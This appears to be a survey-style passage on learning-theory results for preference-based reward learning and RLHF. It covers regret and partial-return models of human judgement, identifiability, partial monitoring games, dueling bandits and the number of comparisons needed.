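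The regret model gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes that evaluators can already recognise optimal decisions. That is plausible for a robot crossing a small grid, but much less plausible for a difficult proof. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which evaluators need to understand only what will happen under the policy they are judging. Regret is also computed from a Q-function, so the transfer problem fully applies to it. Regret-based comparisons could identify the optimal policies in a simulator without constraining the reward in the real world.

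To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare routes in a delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model generally led to better policies. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by where they think it will lead, so a pessimistic guess about the rest can reverse their preference.

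*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes another model of judging, in which people add up the rewards in a segment and then add $V(s_T)$, the value they expect to follow from its final state. Errors in those expectations need not harm the learned policy. If two segments start in the same state, subtracting $V(s_0)$ from both scores doesn't change the comparison. The scores are then the partial returns under the reward $r+V(s')-V(s)$, which is potential shaping with a discount of 1. The optimal policies are therefore unchanged if people expect no further value once the task is over.

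The reward model must be able to represent the subtraction, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same account of choice with rewards that depend only on the current state. Such a reward model can add a bonus for being in a promising state, but it can't subtract the bonus when the robot leaves. A policy trained on it might stay in that state to keep collecting the bonus.

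### What happens if the developer assumes the wrong model

Most developers assume that people judge by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) showed that if people actually judge by regret, these developers would learn the optimal advantage function, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. Using it as a reward preserves the optimal policies, because the highest possible total is 0 and only optimal actions achieve it. This may help explain why standard methods work well even though they describe people's judgments poorly.

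Small errors can spoil this result. Suppose the learned score for the best action in some state is +0.1 instead of 0. If the robot can leave that state and return without losing the gain, it may repeat the loop to collect points and never finish its task. Knox and colleagues removed the problem by shifting the scores so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0. In 90 small grid environments, policies trained on the corrected scores did as well as policies that picked the highest-scoring action.

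Their argument also gives a different interpretation of chatbot training. Developers usually train each response as if nothing followed it (a discount of 0), even though a conversation may last many turns. That looks arbitrary if the reward model measures only immediate reward, but if it measures advantage, the score already includes later consequences and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. This interpretation requires evaluators to consider where each response will take the conversation, which they may not do.

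### Can people learn to judge as the model assumes?

A developer can try to change how people answer instead of fitting the model to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the points system of a delivery game and then asked them to compare routes. Some participants saw the partial return or regret of each route, some learned to calculate it, and others answered a reworded question. The table compares each group with a control group. "Better rewards" means the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

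| Change | People per group | Aimed at partial return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number for each route | 39–43 | Choices shifted; better rewards | Choices shifted; better rewards |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Choices shifted; worse rewards | Choices shifted; better rewards |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Choices shifted; better rewards | No clear shift; better rewards |
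| Rewording the question | 9 | Small shift; better rewards | No significant shift; better rewards |

In the second row's experiment, training made people's choices fit the partial-return model better, but the learned reward functions became worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Data can closely match the assumed model and still leave the important part of the reward undetermined.

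Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a different game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. People trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well.

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people, but its effects are harder to predict. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return, whereas "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to where each route ended up, but the question significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

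These experiments are good evidence that the way developers ask for preferences can change the answers, but they don't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Most groups had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual answers, but many answers from the same person are weaker evidence than the same number from different people. Participants also knew the exact points system, whereas people who compare chatbot responses have no such system.

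Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both partial return and regret. Judgements of partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements of regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if two data sources each distinguish some reward functions that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

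### Choosing when several rewards still fit

The test that Skalse and colleagues propose gives only a yes or no. Ambiguity fails it if the remaining reward functions lead to different answers, even if choosing the wrong one would cost almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the possible cost instead. They call the set of reward functions that fit the data the feasible set, $\mathcal R$. Let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward function is $r$. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss:

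$$x_{\text{robust}}\in\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x)$$

In Wang and colleagues' example with error-free evaluators, the middle outcome could be worth anything between the worst (say 0) and the best (1), so committing to either the sure outcome or the 50/50 gamble could lose almost 0.5. Choosing between them by coin toss loses at most 0.25 on average. This makes the coin toss the robust choice, although it is optimal only if the two options are equally good under the true reward function.

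Lazzati and Metelli also simulated a driver on a three-lane road, where passing a ball, a square or a triangle earned different rewards. They wanted to estimate how much better it was to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, narrowed the possible values to between −0.62 and 1.02. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback, as most existing methods do, could produce an error of 1.64.

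The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy was better. A robust choice can limit the damage from missing information, but it can't supply it. A developer can still use the worst-case loss to decide whether to collect more feedback before relying on the result.

Rob-ReL handles only the problem of estimating the difference in return between two policies. Its guarantee also requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set. When the algorithm treats each comparison as certain, a single mistaken answer can exclude the true reward function from this set, and the worst case it calculates may then be too optimistic.

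## When does learning theory say that partial feedback is enough?

Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated decisions in which the learner sees a signal but not its own loss. Learning from comparisons is one such problem, because a developer sees which response a person preferred but not how good either was. The theory shows how quickly the best possible learner can improve and identifies problems where no learner can reliably succeed, however long it trains.

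In each round of a partial monitoring game, the learner chooses an action and the environment simultaneously chooses an outcome, both from finite lists. For each pair of action and outcome, a loss table gives the learner's loss and a signal table gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables from the start, but in each round it sees only the signal, not the outcome or the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

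Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a spam filter as an example. The filter can either label a message itself or output "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals the correct label.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label as spam | 0 | 1 | Blank | Blank |
| Label as not spam | 1 | 0 | Blank | Blank |
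| Say "don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | "Spam" | "Not spam" |

### Can the learner estimate the difference between two actions?

The learner needs only the differences in expected loss between actions to choose well. Let $\ell_a$ be the row of losses for action $a$, with one entry for each outcome. Let $S_a$ be the action's signal matrix, in which each signal has a row with a 1 for every outcome that produces it and a 0 elsewhere. If the outcomes occur with probabilities $p$, the action's expected loss is $\ell_a\cdot p$, and $S_a p$ gives the frequency of each signal.

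A game is globally observable if, for any two actions that could each be the best, there are weights $w_c$ such that

$$\ell_a-\ell_b=\sum_c S_c^{\top}w_c$$

In other words, the learner can calculate the difference in expected loss by adding and subtracting signal frequencies. In the spam filter, the losses are (0, 1) for labelling a message spam and (1, 0) for labelling it not spam, so the difference is (−1, 1). The two labelling actions always produce a blank, which gives only the row (1, 1), no multiple of which equals (−1, 1). Saying "don't know" gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the first from the second gives (−1, 1).

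Unlike global observability, local observability limits the loss a learner must accept to get the signals it needs. It concerns neighbours, which are pairs of actions where a small change in the outcome probabilities can switch the best choice from one to the other. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) defines it as the learner being able to estimate the difference in loss between neighbours using only their own signals and those of actions whose losses are a weighted average of theirs. When two neighbours are almost equally good, all these actions have almost the same loss, so the learner can gather information with little extra loss.

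Suppose saying "don't know" carries a loss of 0.3. It is then the best action when between 30% and 70% of messages are spam. If the share is close to 30%, the filter must choose between saying "don't know" and labelling messages as not spam, and finding out which is better adds almost no loss. If the loss is 0.8 instead, saying "don't know" is never the best action, but it is still the only one that produces information. When half the messages are spam, each use has an expected loss 0.3 higher than guessing.

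*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proved that when outcomes are drawn at random from fixed probabilities, every finite game belongs to one of four classes. The table gives the lowest worst-case regret a learner can guarantee for each class, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Regret after $T$ rounds | Average regret after a million rounds | Spam filter |
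|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always at least as good as the others | 0 | 0 | "Don't know" is free |
| Easy | Locally observable | $\sqrt T$ | 0.001 | "Don't know" costs up to 0.5 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 | "Don't know" costs more than 0.5 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to $T$ | Doesn't shrink | "Don't know" is unavailable |

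The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off between gathering information and using it. If the learner gives up reward in $m$ rounds to gather information, its estimate is off by roughly $1/\sqrt m$, and it may lose that much in each of the other rounds. Its total regret is then about $m+T/\sqrt m$, which is smallest when $m$ is roughly $T^{2/3}$. In a million rounds, the learner should therefore gather information about 10,000 times.

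In both easy and hard games, the average regret shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does as well as the best fixed action. The feedback is insufficient in principle only in hopeless games. Even in those games, a learner may do well by luck, since the classes describe the worst case. Bartók and colleagues also found that some hard games allow regret of order $\sqrt T$ when the outcome probabilities are favourable.

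### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page, and the method whose result the user clicks wins.

Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, studied a version of the dueling bandit problem where every option has a hidden gain of 0 or 1 in each round. The learner picks two options and receives the average of their gains, but sees only a win, a loss or a tie. With four options, there are 10 different duels (including each option against itself) and 16 possible combinations of gains.

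They proved that this game is easy. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the gains of options A and B. If A wins, its gain must be 1 and B's must be 0, so the difference is exactly 1. If A loses, the difference is −1, and if they tie, it is 0. Therefore

$$x_A-x_B=\mathbf 1[\text{A wins}]-\mathbf 1[\text{A loses}]$$

where each term on the right is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The signals thus reveal the difference in gains. If the learner wants to compare two duels, such as A against C and B against C, it can use half this difference, because C's share cancels. If the duels have no option in common, it can change one option at a time and add the results.

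Duels also satisfy local observability, because the learner can compare two similar options without giving up much reward. A duel between A and B earns the average of their gains, so when the two are nearly equal, it earns almost as much as choosing the better one. The learner still can't tell what either option is worth, since every duel is a tie whether all options gain 0 or all gain 1, but it doesn't need to know this to choose between them.

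The classification did not at first fully cover this game. A duel between two different options is never better than using the better option twice, so theorists call it a degenerate action. But an option's duel with itself reveals nothing, so all the information comes from degenerate actions. Bartók and colleagues left such games out when they classified games where an adversary chooses the outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári later added them.

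Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015) presented the REX3 algorithm in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*. REX3 gives every option a weight, draws two options according to their weights, then raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's. Its regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ options is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. This matches the guarantee of the standard algorithm it was based on, which receives the gain of the option it picks. With gains of 0 or 1, switching from numerical rewards to comparisons therefore doesn't worsen the rate.

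### Wins of different sizes

The proof fails if gains can take values between 0 and 1, because a win no longer shows how large the difference was. A made-up example with two options shows how serious this problem can be.

| | 40% of rounds | 60% of rounds | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A gains 1, B gains 0 | A gains 0, B gains 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| World 2 | A gains 0.1, B gains 0 | A gains 0, B gains 1 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

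A wins 40% of duels in both worlds, and B wins the other 60%. But on average, A is better by 0.34 in World 1, and B is better by 0.56 in World 2.

The learner can't tell which world it is in, because each possible duel produces the same signals equally often in both. A given learner will therefore behave the same way in both, on average. Let $q$ be the average share of its picks that go to A. In World 1, it loses 0.34 whenever it picks B instead of A, so its average regret per round is $0.34(1-q)$. In World 2, its average regret is $0.56q$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

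$$0.34(1-q)=0.56q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{0.34}{0.90}\approx0.38$$

Both are then about 0.21, so any learner loses at least that much per round in one of the worlds. After a million rounds, its total regret would be over 211,000. A learner that always follows the majority loses nothing in World 2 but 0.34 per round in World 1.

Linear algebra gives the same answer. The four outcomes are A gains 1, B gains 0.1, A gains 0.1 and B gains 1, so the gain differences (A minus B) are 1, −0.1, 0.1 and −1. The row for A winning is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the row for A losing is (0, 1, 0, 1). Any linear combination of these rows has equal first and third entries, so it can't match the gain differences, where those entries are 1 and 0.1. The game is therefore not globally observable, which makes it hopeless.

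The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose gains can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and every option except A gains 0. A wins all its duels whether it gains 0.5 or 1, so even adding more options wouldn't reveal the size of its lead.

Every duel in this example correctly shows which option gained more in that round. Option A wins some duels and loses others because the gains vary, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model, mixed results come from noise in people's judgments. The win rate is 40% either way, so the learner can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

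Whether the example is hopeless also depends on the goal. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a common definition of regret based on how often the best option would beat the ones the learner picked. Under that definition, B is the right choice in both worlds, and comparisons are enough to find it. REX3 would favour B too. Gajane and colleagues note that when the signal shows only which option won, the algorithm estimates how often an option wins rather than how much it gains.

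### What makes the size of the gap observable again?

One solution is to assume a known link function. If the better option must win more than half its duels, A can't be better on average while winning only 40%, which rules out World 1. But this assumption adds no evidence, and the learner will choose the wrong option if World 1 is real.

Gains of 0 or 1 have a link function built in. If we split ties evenly, A's win rate is

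$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1+\mu_A-\mu_B}{2}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average gains. A learner that applied this formula to A's 40% win rate would conclude that B is better by 0.2. In fact, A is better by 0.34 in World 1 and B is better by 0.56 in World 2. The guarantee of $\sqrt T$ regret depends on the gains really being 0 or 1.

Another solution is a signal that measures the gap. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $\langle\phi_a,\theta\rangle$, with unknown weights $\theta$. When the learner picks options $a$ and $b$, it sees

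$$y=\langle\phi_a-\phi_b,\theta\rangle+\text{noise}$$

In the two-worlds example, signals like this would average +0.34 in World 1 and −0.56 in World 2, so the learner would soon identify the better option. Kirschner and colleagues show that this version is easy, with regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$, the same order they obtain for a learner that receives noisy rewards directly.

One-bit answers are still enough if they fit the linear model. If we record a win for A as +1 and a loss as −1, the model holds as long as the average answer equals the gap. A would then win 67% of the time when the gap is 0.34 in its favour, and 22% of the time when the gap is 0.56 in B's favour.

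Comparisons with options of known value would also help. Suppose a third option always gains 0.5. A beats it 40% of the time in World 1 and never in World 2, so comparing A with it helps tell the worlds apart. Bartók and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which a seller sets a price and learns only whether the customer bought. Trying different prices reveals how much customers are willing to pay but can lose the seller money, and they classify this game as hard.

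For example, suppose the possible prices are $1, $2 and $3, and the seller counts a lost sale as a loss of $2 and a sale below the customer's limit as a loss of the difference. If half the customers would pay at most $1 and the other half at most $3, prices of $1 and $3 both lose $1 on average, and a price of $2 loses $1.50. The seller may still have to try $2 to find out whether $1 or $3 is better, because customers with a $1 limit and customers with a $2 limit all buy at $1 and all refuse at $3.

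Even in an easy game, learning can take a long time. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) gives an example where the signal mixes an action's own loss, weighted by $\varepsilon$, with the average loss of all actions. The game is easy for any positive $\varepsilon$, because subtracting one signal from another removes the average. But if $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner must multiply the result by 100 to recover the difference in losses, which would also multiply any noise in the signals by 100.

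### When the learner can compare only some pairs

In an ordinary dueling bandit problem, the learner can compare any two options. Kirschner and colleagues also consider a version that allows only certain pairs. We can draw this as a graph, with the options as points and a line between each pair the learner may compare.

Suppose A and C are both worth about 0.9, B is worth 0.1, and the learner can compare A with B and B with C, but not A with C. It can work out the gap between A and C by adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. But each of these comparisons gives an average reward of 0.5, which is 0.4 less than using A or C twice. Comparing A and C directly would sacrifice almost no reward, because they are nearly equal. Banning that one comparison moves the problem from easy to hard if the options have no features in common.

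Kirschner and colleagues give an upper bound on regret for this version that grows roughly as $(dWT)^{2/3}$, where $W$ is the largest number of steps needed to connect any two options that could each be the best. If no path connects two such options, the problem is hopeless. For example, a learner that can compare A only with B, and C only with D, cannot find out whether A is better than C.

In RLHF, no path of comparisons normally connects responses to different prompts, but this is the same harmless ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues found. A missing path between responses to the same prompt is more serious. Suppose people compared short answers only with other short answers, and long answers only with other long ones. They might rank each group perfectly without revealing whether the best short answer is better than the best long one. A reward model could still compare the two groups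 if it learned the value of features that appear in both, but it couldn't learn the value of length itself if all the answers within each group were equally long.

Changing the goal can also make a problem hard, even when every comparison is allowed. An option's Borda score is its average win rate against the other options. Suppose A beats B half the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. A has a higher Borda score than B (0.7 against 0.55), but the learner can discover this only by comparing both with C, which has the lowest score (0.25).

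When an adversary can change the win rates, regret measured by Borda scores grows at least as fast as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for $K$ options and $T$ comparisons, according to *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020). *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) shows that the exponent on $T$ can still be 2/3 when the win rates are fixed and depend on known features of the options.

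### How far does this apply to large models?

The classification by Bartók and colleagues covers only finite games, and even simple comparison problems produce very large ones. With 30 options that each gain 0 or 1, there are more than a billion possible outcomes, and a chatbot has far more than 30 possible responses. Kirschner and colleagues prove that the same four classes also cover linear games, which can have infinitely many outcomes, as long as the list of actions is finite. Without the linear structure, a game can fall outside the four classes. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a proof that for any exponent between 1/2 and 1, there is a game with infinitely many outcomes whose regret grows essentially as the number of rounds raised to that exponent. Kirschner and colleagues say that the classification of games with continuous actions is still open.

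The learner in a partial monitoring game also knows exactly how the signals depend on the hidden outcomes. A developer who trains on human comparisons has to assume this relationship, usually by choosing the Bradley–Terry model. If the assumption is wrong, the developer may be relying on a guarantee for an easy game when the actual game is hopeless.

The distinction between easy and hard games probably matters less for RLHF than for a product that learns from its customers. Regret adds up the losses from every poor option the learner tries, but a poor response shown to paid evaluators mainly takes up their time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe another goal, pure exploration, in which every comparison counts the same, however bad the options are. That is closer to how developers collect preference data. Hopeless games are just as serious here, though, because even unlimited comparisons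 leave the best option undetermined.

The basic theory also treats each action separately, whereas a reward model applies what it learns from one response to others. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) begin to address this in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*. Their learner sees a context, such as the text of a prompt, before each decision and uses a general prediction model to estimate the probabilities of the hidden outcomes. Their efficient algorithms achieve the usual growth rates of $\sqrt T$ in easy games and $T^{2/3}$ in hard ones.

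The new method performed better than earlier ones when tested on a system that chooses between a cheap language model and an expensive one. The system can find out whether the cheap model's answer was right only by consulting the expensive model, which is assumed to be always correct.

This result allows generalisation between prompts, but it requires finite lists of actions and outcomes, known loss and signal tables, and a class of prediction models that includes the true one. It also excludes degenerate actions, so it doesn't directly cover dueling bandits, where every informative comparison is degenerate.

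## How many comparisons are needed, and of what?

Even when comparisons could in principle identify the best policy, a developer has to pay for every judgement. The number of human judgements needed to reach a given accuracy, called query complexity, depends heavily on which pairs people compare. A few hundred judgements can be enough to measure the gap between two similar responses, but measuring the gap between two very different ones may take millions.

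### Asking only when the plausible rewards disagree

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm expects a numerical reward. Wang and colleagues found a way to run one on comparisons, by putting a program they call the preference-to-reward interface between the algorithm and the evaluators. It works like this:

1. The interface starts with a set of reward functions that might be the true one. It also records one trajectory of random behaviour to use as a benchmark.
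2. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new trajectory, the interface calculates how much better than the benchmark it is under each reward function in the set. If the results nearly agree, the interface returns one of them without asking anyone.
3. If the results disagree, people compare the new trajectory with the benchmark many times. The interface uses the link function to convert the win rate into a reward gap, and returns that.
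4. It then removes any reward function that fits the measured gaps poorly.

For example, if the new trajectory wins 73 of 100 comparisons with the benchmark, the logistic link gives a reward gap of about 1. The interface would then probably drop a reward function that put the gap at 3. The remaining functions also tend to agree about trajectories similar to the new one, so people may never have to judge those. The algorithm learns only how much better each trajectory is than the benchmark, which is enough to find the best policy.

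Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with the true rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of human answers is at most

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss in return that the developer will accept, $g(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error in the rewards that keeps the algorithm within that loss, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible gaps. The eluder dimension, $d_R$, measures the complexity of the class of reward functions. It is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which no gap can be determined from the earlier ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $d_R$ is about $d$, because $d$ well-chosen gaps determine the $d$ weights. The interface asks people about roughly $d_R$ trajectories and needs about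 $d_R/(\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2)$ comparisons for each.

The theorem assumes that the starting set contains the true reward function and that the developer knows the link function. Without a known link and a minimum slope, the best policy can be impossible to identify, as the gambling examples showed.

The bound on human answers doesn't grow with the number of practice runs, but it can still exceed that number. In an environment with 100 combinations of state and action, 10 steps per run, and $\alpha=0.2$, the bound on human answers is about 250 times the bound on practice runs if people compare single steps. Both are upper limits, so the real ratio may be quite different.

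Two simpler designs have drawbacks. A developer could ask people about every trajectory the algorithm produces, but the workload would grow with the number of practice runs, and training would stop at every step to wait for answers. Alternatively, a developer could learn the whole reward function first, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues point out that, without a good existing dataset, this requires finding informative trajectories in advance, which can be as hard as the original learning problem. The interface doesn't need this separate search because the learning algorithm already explores as it trains.

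Rankings might reduce the number of requests further. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, a ranking of $K$ trajectories contains $K/2$ independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues prove that rankings can therefore cut the number of requests by a factor of about $K$ when $K$ is small. But they doubt this would hold for people. The proof relies on showing one evaluator several copies of the same two trajectories in a single list, and an evaluator is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

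### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The slope of the link function matters so much because the logistic curve flattens quickly. If the better option wins with probability $p$, then $n$ comparisons measure the reward gap with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1. The last column assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time.

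| True gap | Win rate of the better option | Comparisons needed | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 490 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 660 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million | 2.8 billion |

When the gap between two options is large, information about its size comes from upsets, where the worse option wins. A developer needs about 100 upsets to estimate their frequency to within 10%, and at a gap of 10 an upset happens only once in about 22,000 comparisons. Random answers make the gap much harder to estimate because they produce upsets unrelated to it.

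If people could instead report the difference they felt as a number, with the same random error that makes their choices inconsistent, averaging about 330 reports would be enough, however large the gap between the options. Recording only the choice therefore loses little information when the options are evenly matched, but nearly all of it when they are far apart.

Often this doesn't matter. At a gap of 10, a single answer almost certainly identifies the better response, and a developer may not care how much better it is. The size of a large gap matters when a small chance of a terrible outcome has to be weighed against a likely small improvement.

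The table also helps explain why $\alpha$ is squared in the bound of Wang and colleagues. Their theorem covers any known link function that is steep enough, including ones with random answers for which the number of comparisons grows with the square of $1/\alpha$. With a purely logistic link, the noise shrinks as the curve flattens, so one factor of $1/\alpha$ should be enough. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves such a bound for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, with a method that needs about $d^3/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. If gaps can reach 5, replacing $1/\alpha^2$ with $1/\alpha$ lowers that factor from about 23,000 to 150.

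### Comparing good options with each other

The preference-to-reward interface compares each trajectory with a single one generated by random behaviour. As the policy improves, its trajectories beat that benchmark more easily, so the comparisons become less informative just when the developer wants finer distinctions.

Using responses of intermediate quality reduces the number of comparisons needed to measure a large gap. Suppose A is 10 better than B, and three other responses lie between them at intervals of 2.5. Estimating the total gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million comparisons if A is compared directly with B, but only about 23,000 if the four smaller gaps are measured and added up. However, the developer needs to have these intermediate responses, and the link function has to be correct for each gap.

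A learner that only wants to find the best option can do better still by comparing the leading candidates with each other. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, present an algorithm called GINOP that does this. In each round, it chooses the pair that maximises

$$\hat f(x)+\hat f(x')+\omega(x,x')$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated reward and $\omega(x,x')$ is the uncertainty about the gap between the two options. The first two terms favour good options. The third favours pairs whose gap is still unclear, and it is zero if both options are the same, which discourages the algorithm from wasting a comparison.

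When rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features, GINOP's regret over $T$ comparisons is at most of order

$$d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa$ is $1/\alpha$, the reciprocal of the smallest slope, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, it is about 22,000. Earlier methods for this problem had bounds in which $\kappa$ multiplied $\sqrt T$, so every stage of learning paid for the flattest part of the curve. In the new bound, the main term depends on the slope where the best option meets itself, and there the gap is zero and the curve is at its steepest. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preference feedback can be as statistically efficient as observed rewards.

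That conclusion applies to the long run. With 10 features and rewards between −5 and 5, $\kappa d^3$ remains the larger of the two terms for about the first 4.9 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. With rewards between −1 and 1, it remains larger for about the first 910,000. GINOP may do much better in practice than its bound. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 comparisons, it had lower regret than most rival methods, and about the same regret as the one rival whose bound also doesn't multiply $\sqrt T$ by $\kappa$.

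The result also makes the strong assumptions that people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one, and that the learner can choose any pair to compare. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cover reward functions more complicated than weighted sums, but finding the best pair efficiently is still an open problem in general.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) calls exponential dependence on the reward range a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the paper studies a fixed dataset, where the developer can't replace lopsided comparisons with closer ones. If returns range from 0 to $V$, its error bound contains the factor $Ve^{2V}$, so raising $V$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given error by about 220. Ben Yahmed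 and colleagues don't remove the exponential factor either, but it eventually stops mattering because their learner chooses the pairs.

Evenly matched pairs can still be uninformative if they all test the same thing. If a reward depends on correctness and length, ten comparisons between answers that differ only in length contain no information about correctness. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this by using D-optimal design, a standard method from experimental design. In a simplified version, the developer starts with one unit of information about each feature, adds one unit to a feature's total for every comparison that tests it, and chooses comparisons to maximise the product of the totals. Ten comparisons of length give $11\times1=11$, while five of each feature give $6\times6=36$.

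Their algorithm collects a large batch of candidate pairs, then asks people to compare only the most informative ones. The number of batches grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$, so many evaluators can work in parallel. In the worst case, selecting pairs saves few questions, because any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ must sometimes ask a number of questions proportional to $T$. But in a simulation where a cart had to balance a pole, the version that selected pairs performed best and used significantly fewer answers. Those answers were generated from the task's true reward function, so the test included no human inconsistency beyond what the model assumes.

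### One judgement for a whole episode

When someone judges a whole episode, such as a long proof or a robot's attempt at a task, the learner must work out which steps deserve the credit. This seems to require a great many comparisons. A reward model might overrate one step by 5 and underrate another by 5, and the errors would cancel in any episode that contains both steps. The model would then overrate a new policy that takes only the first step.

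Jia and colleagues show that varied data usually expose such mistakes. For example, two routes might lead into a junction and two lead out, with all four combinations in the data. If the model's total is right for every combination, it must make the same error on both routes in and the opposite error on both routes out. The errors then cancel for any policy that passes through the junction. If the model overrated one route in and underrated the other, some totals would be wrong, and the data would reveal this.

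Jia and colleagues prove that it is enough for the data to cover individual choices rather than whole sequences of them, and that the amount of data required grows only as a power of the episode's length $H$. Suppose a random policy collected the data from episodes of 40 steps, with a choice of left or right at each. Any particular sequence of 40 choices has a probability of about one in a trillion, but each individual choice appears in half the episodes if earlier choices don't affect the later situations. In this example, the factor in their bound is about $H^3\times2=128{,}000$, compared with a trillion for covering whole sequences. They prove similar bounds for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, with the additional factor for the reward range.

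The benefit is much smaller for chatbots. If each word is a step, the situation at that step is the whole text so far, which only one sequence of words can produce. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the individual choices then amounts to covering whole responses. The theorem is more useful for robots, which can reach the same position in many ways.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that collects its own data and learns only from each episode's total reward. It finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, where the coverability coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, measures how hard it is for one dataset to represent everything the candidate policies might do. This bound is only about $H$ times larger than the bound for a comparable algorithm that receives the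 reward for each step. A version that learns from comparisons has the same bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how steeply choices respond to reward.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm estimates the reward of each step and the value of future steps together. They show that learning a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration can fail completely, because a wrong model may keep the learner from ever collecting the data that would correct it.

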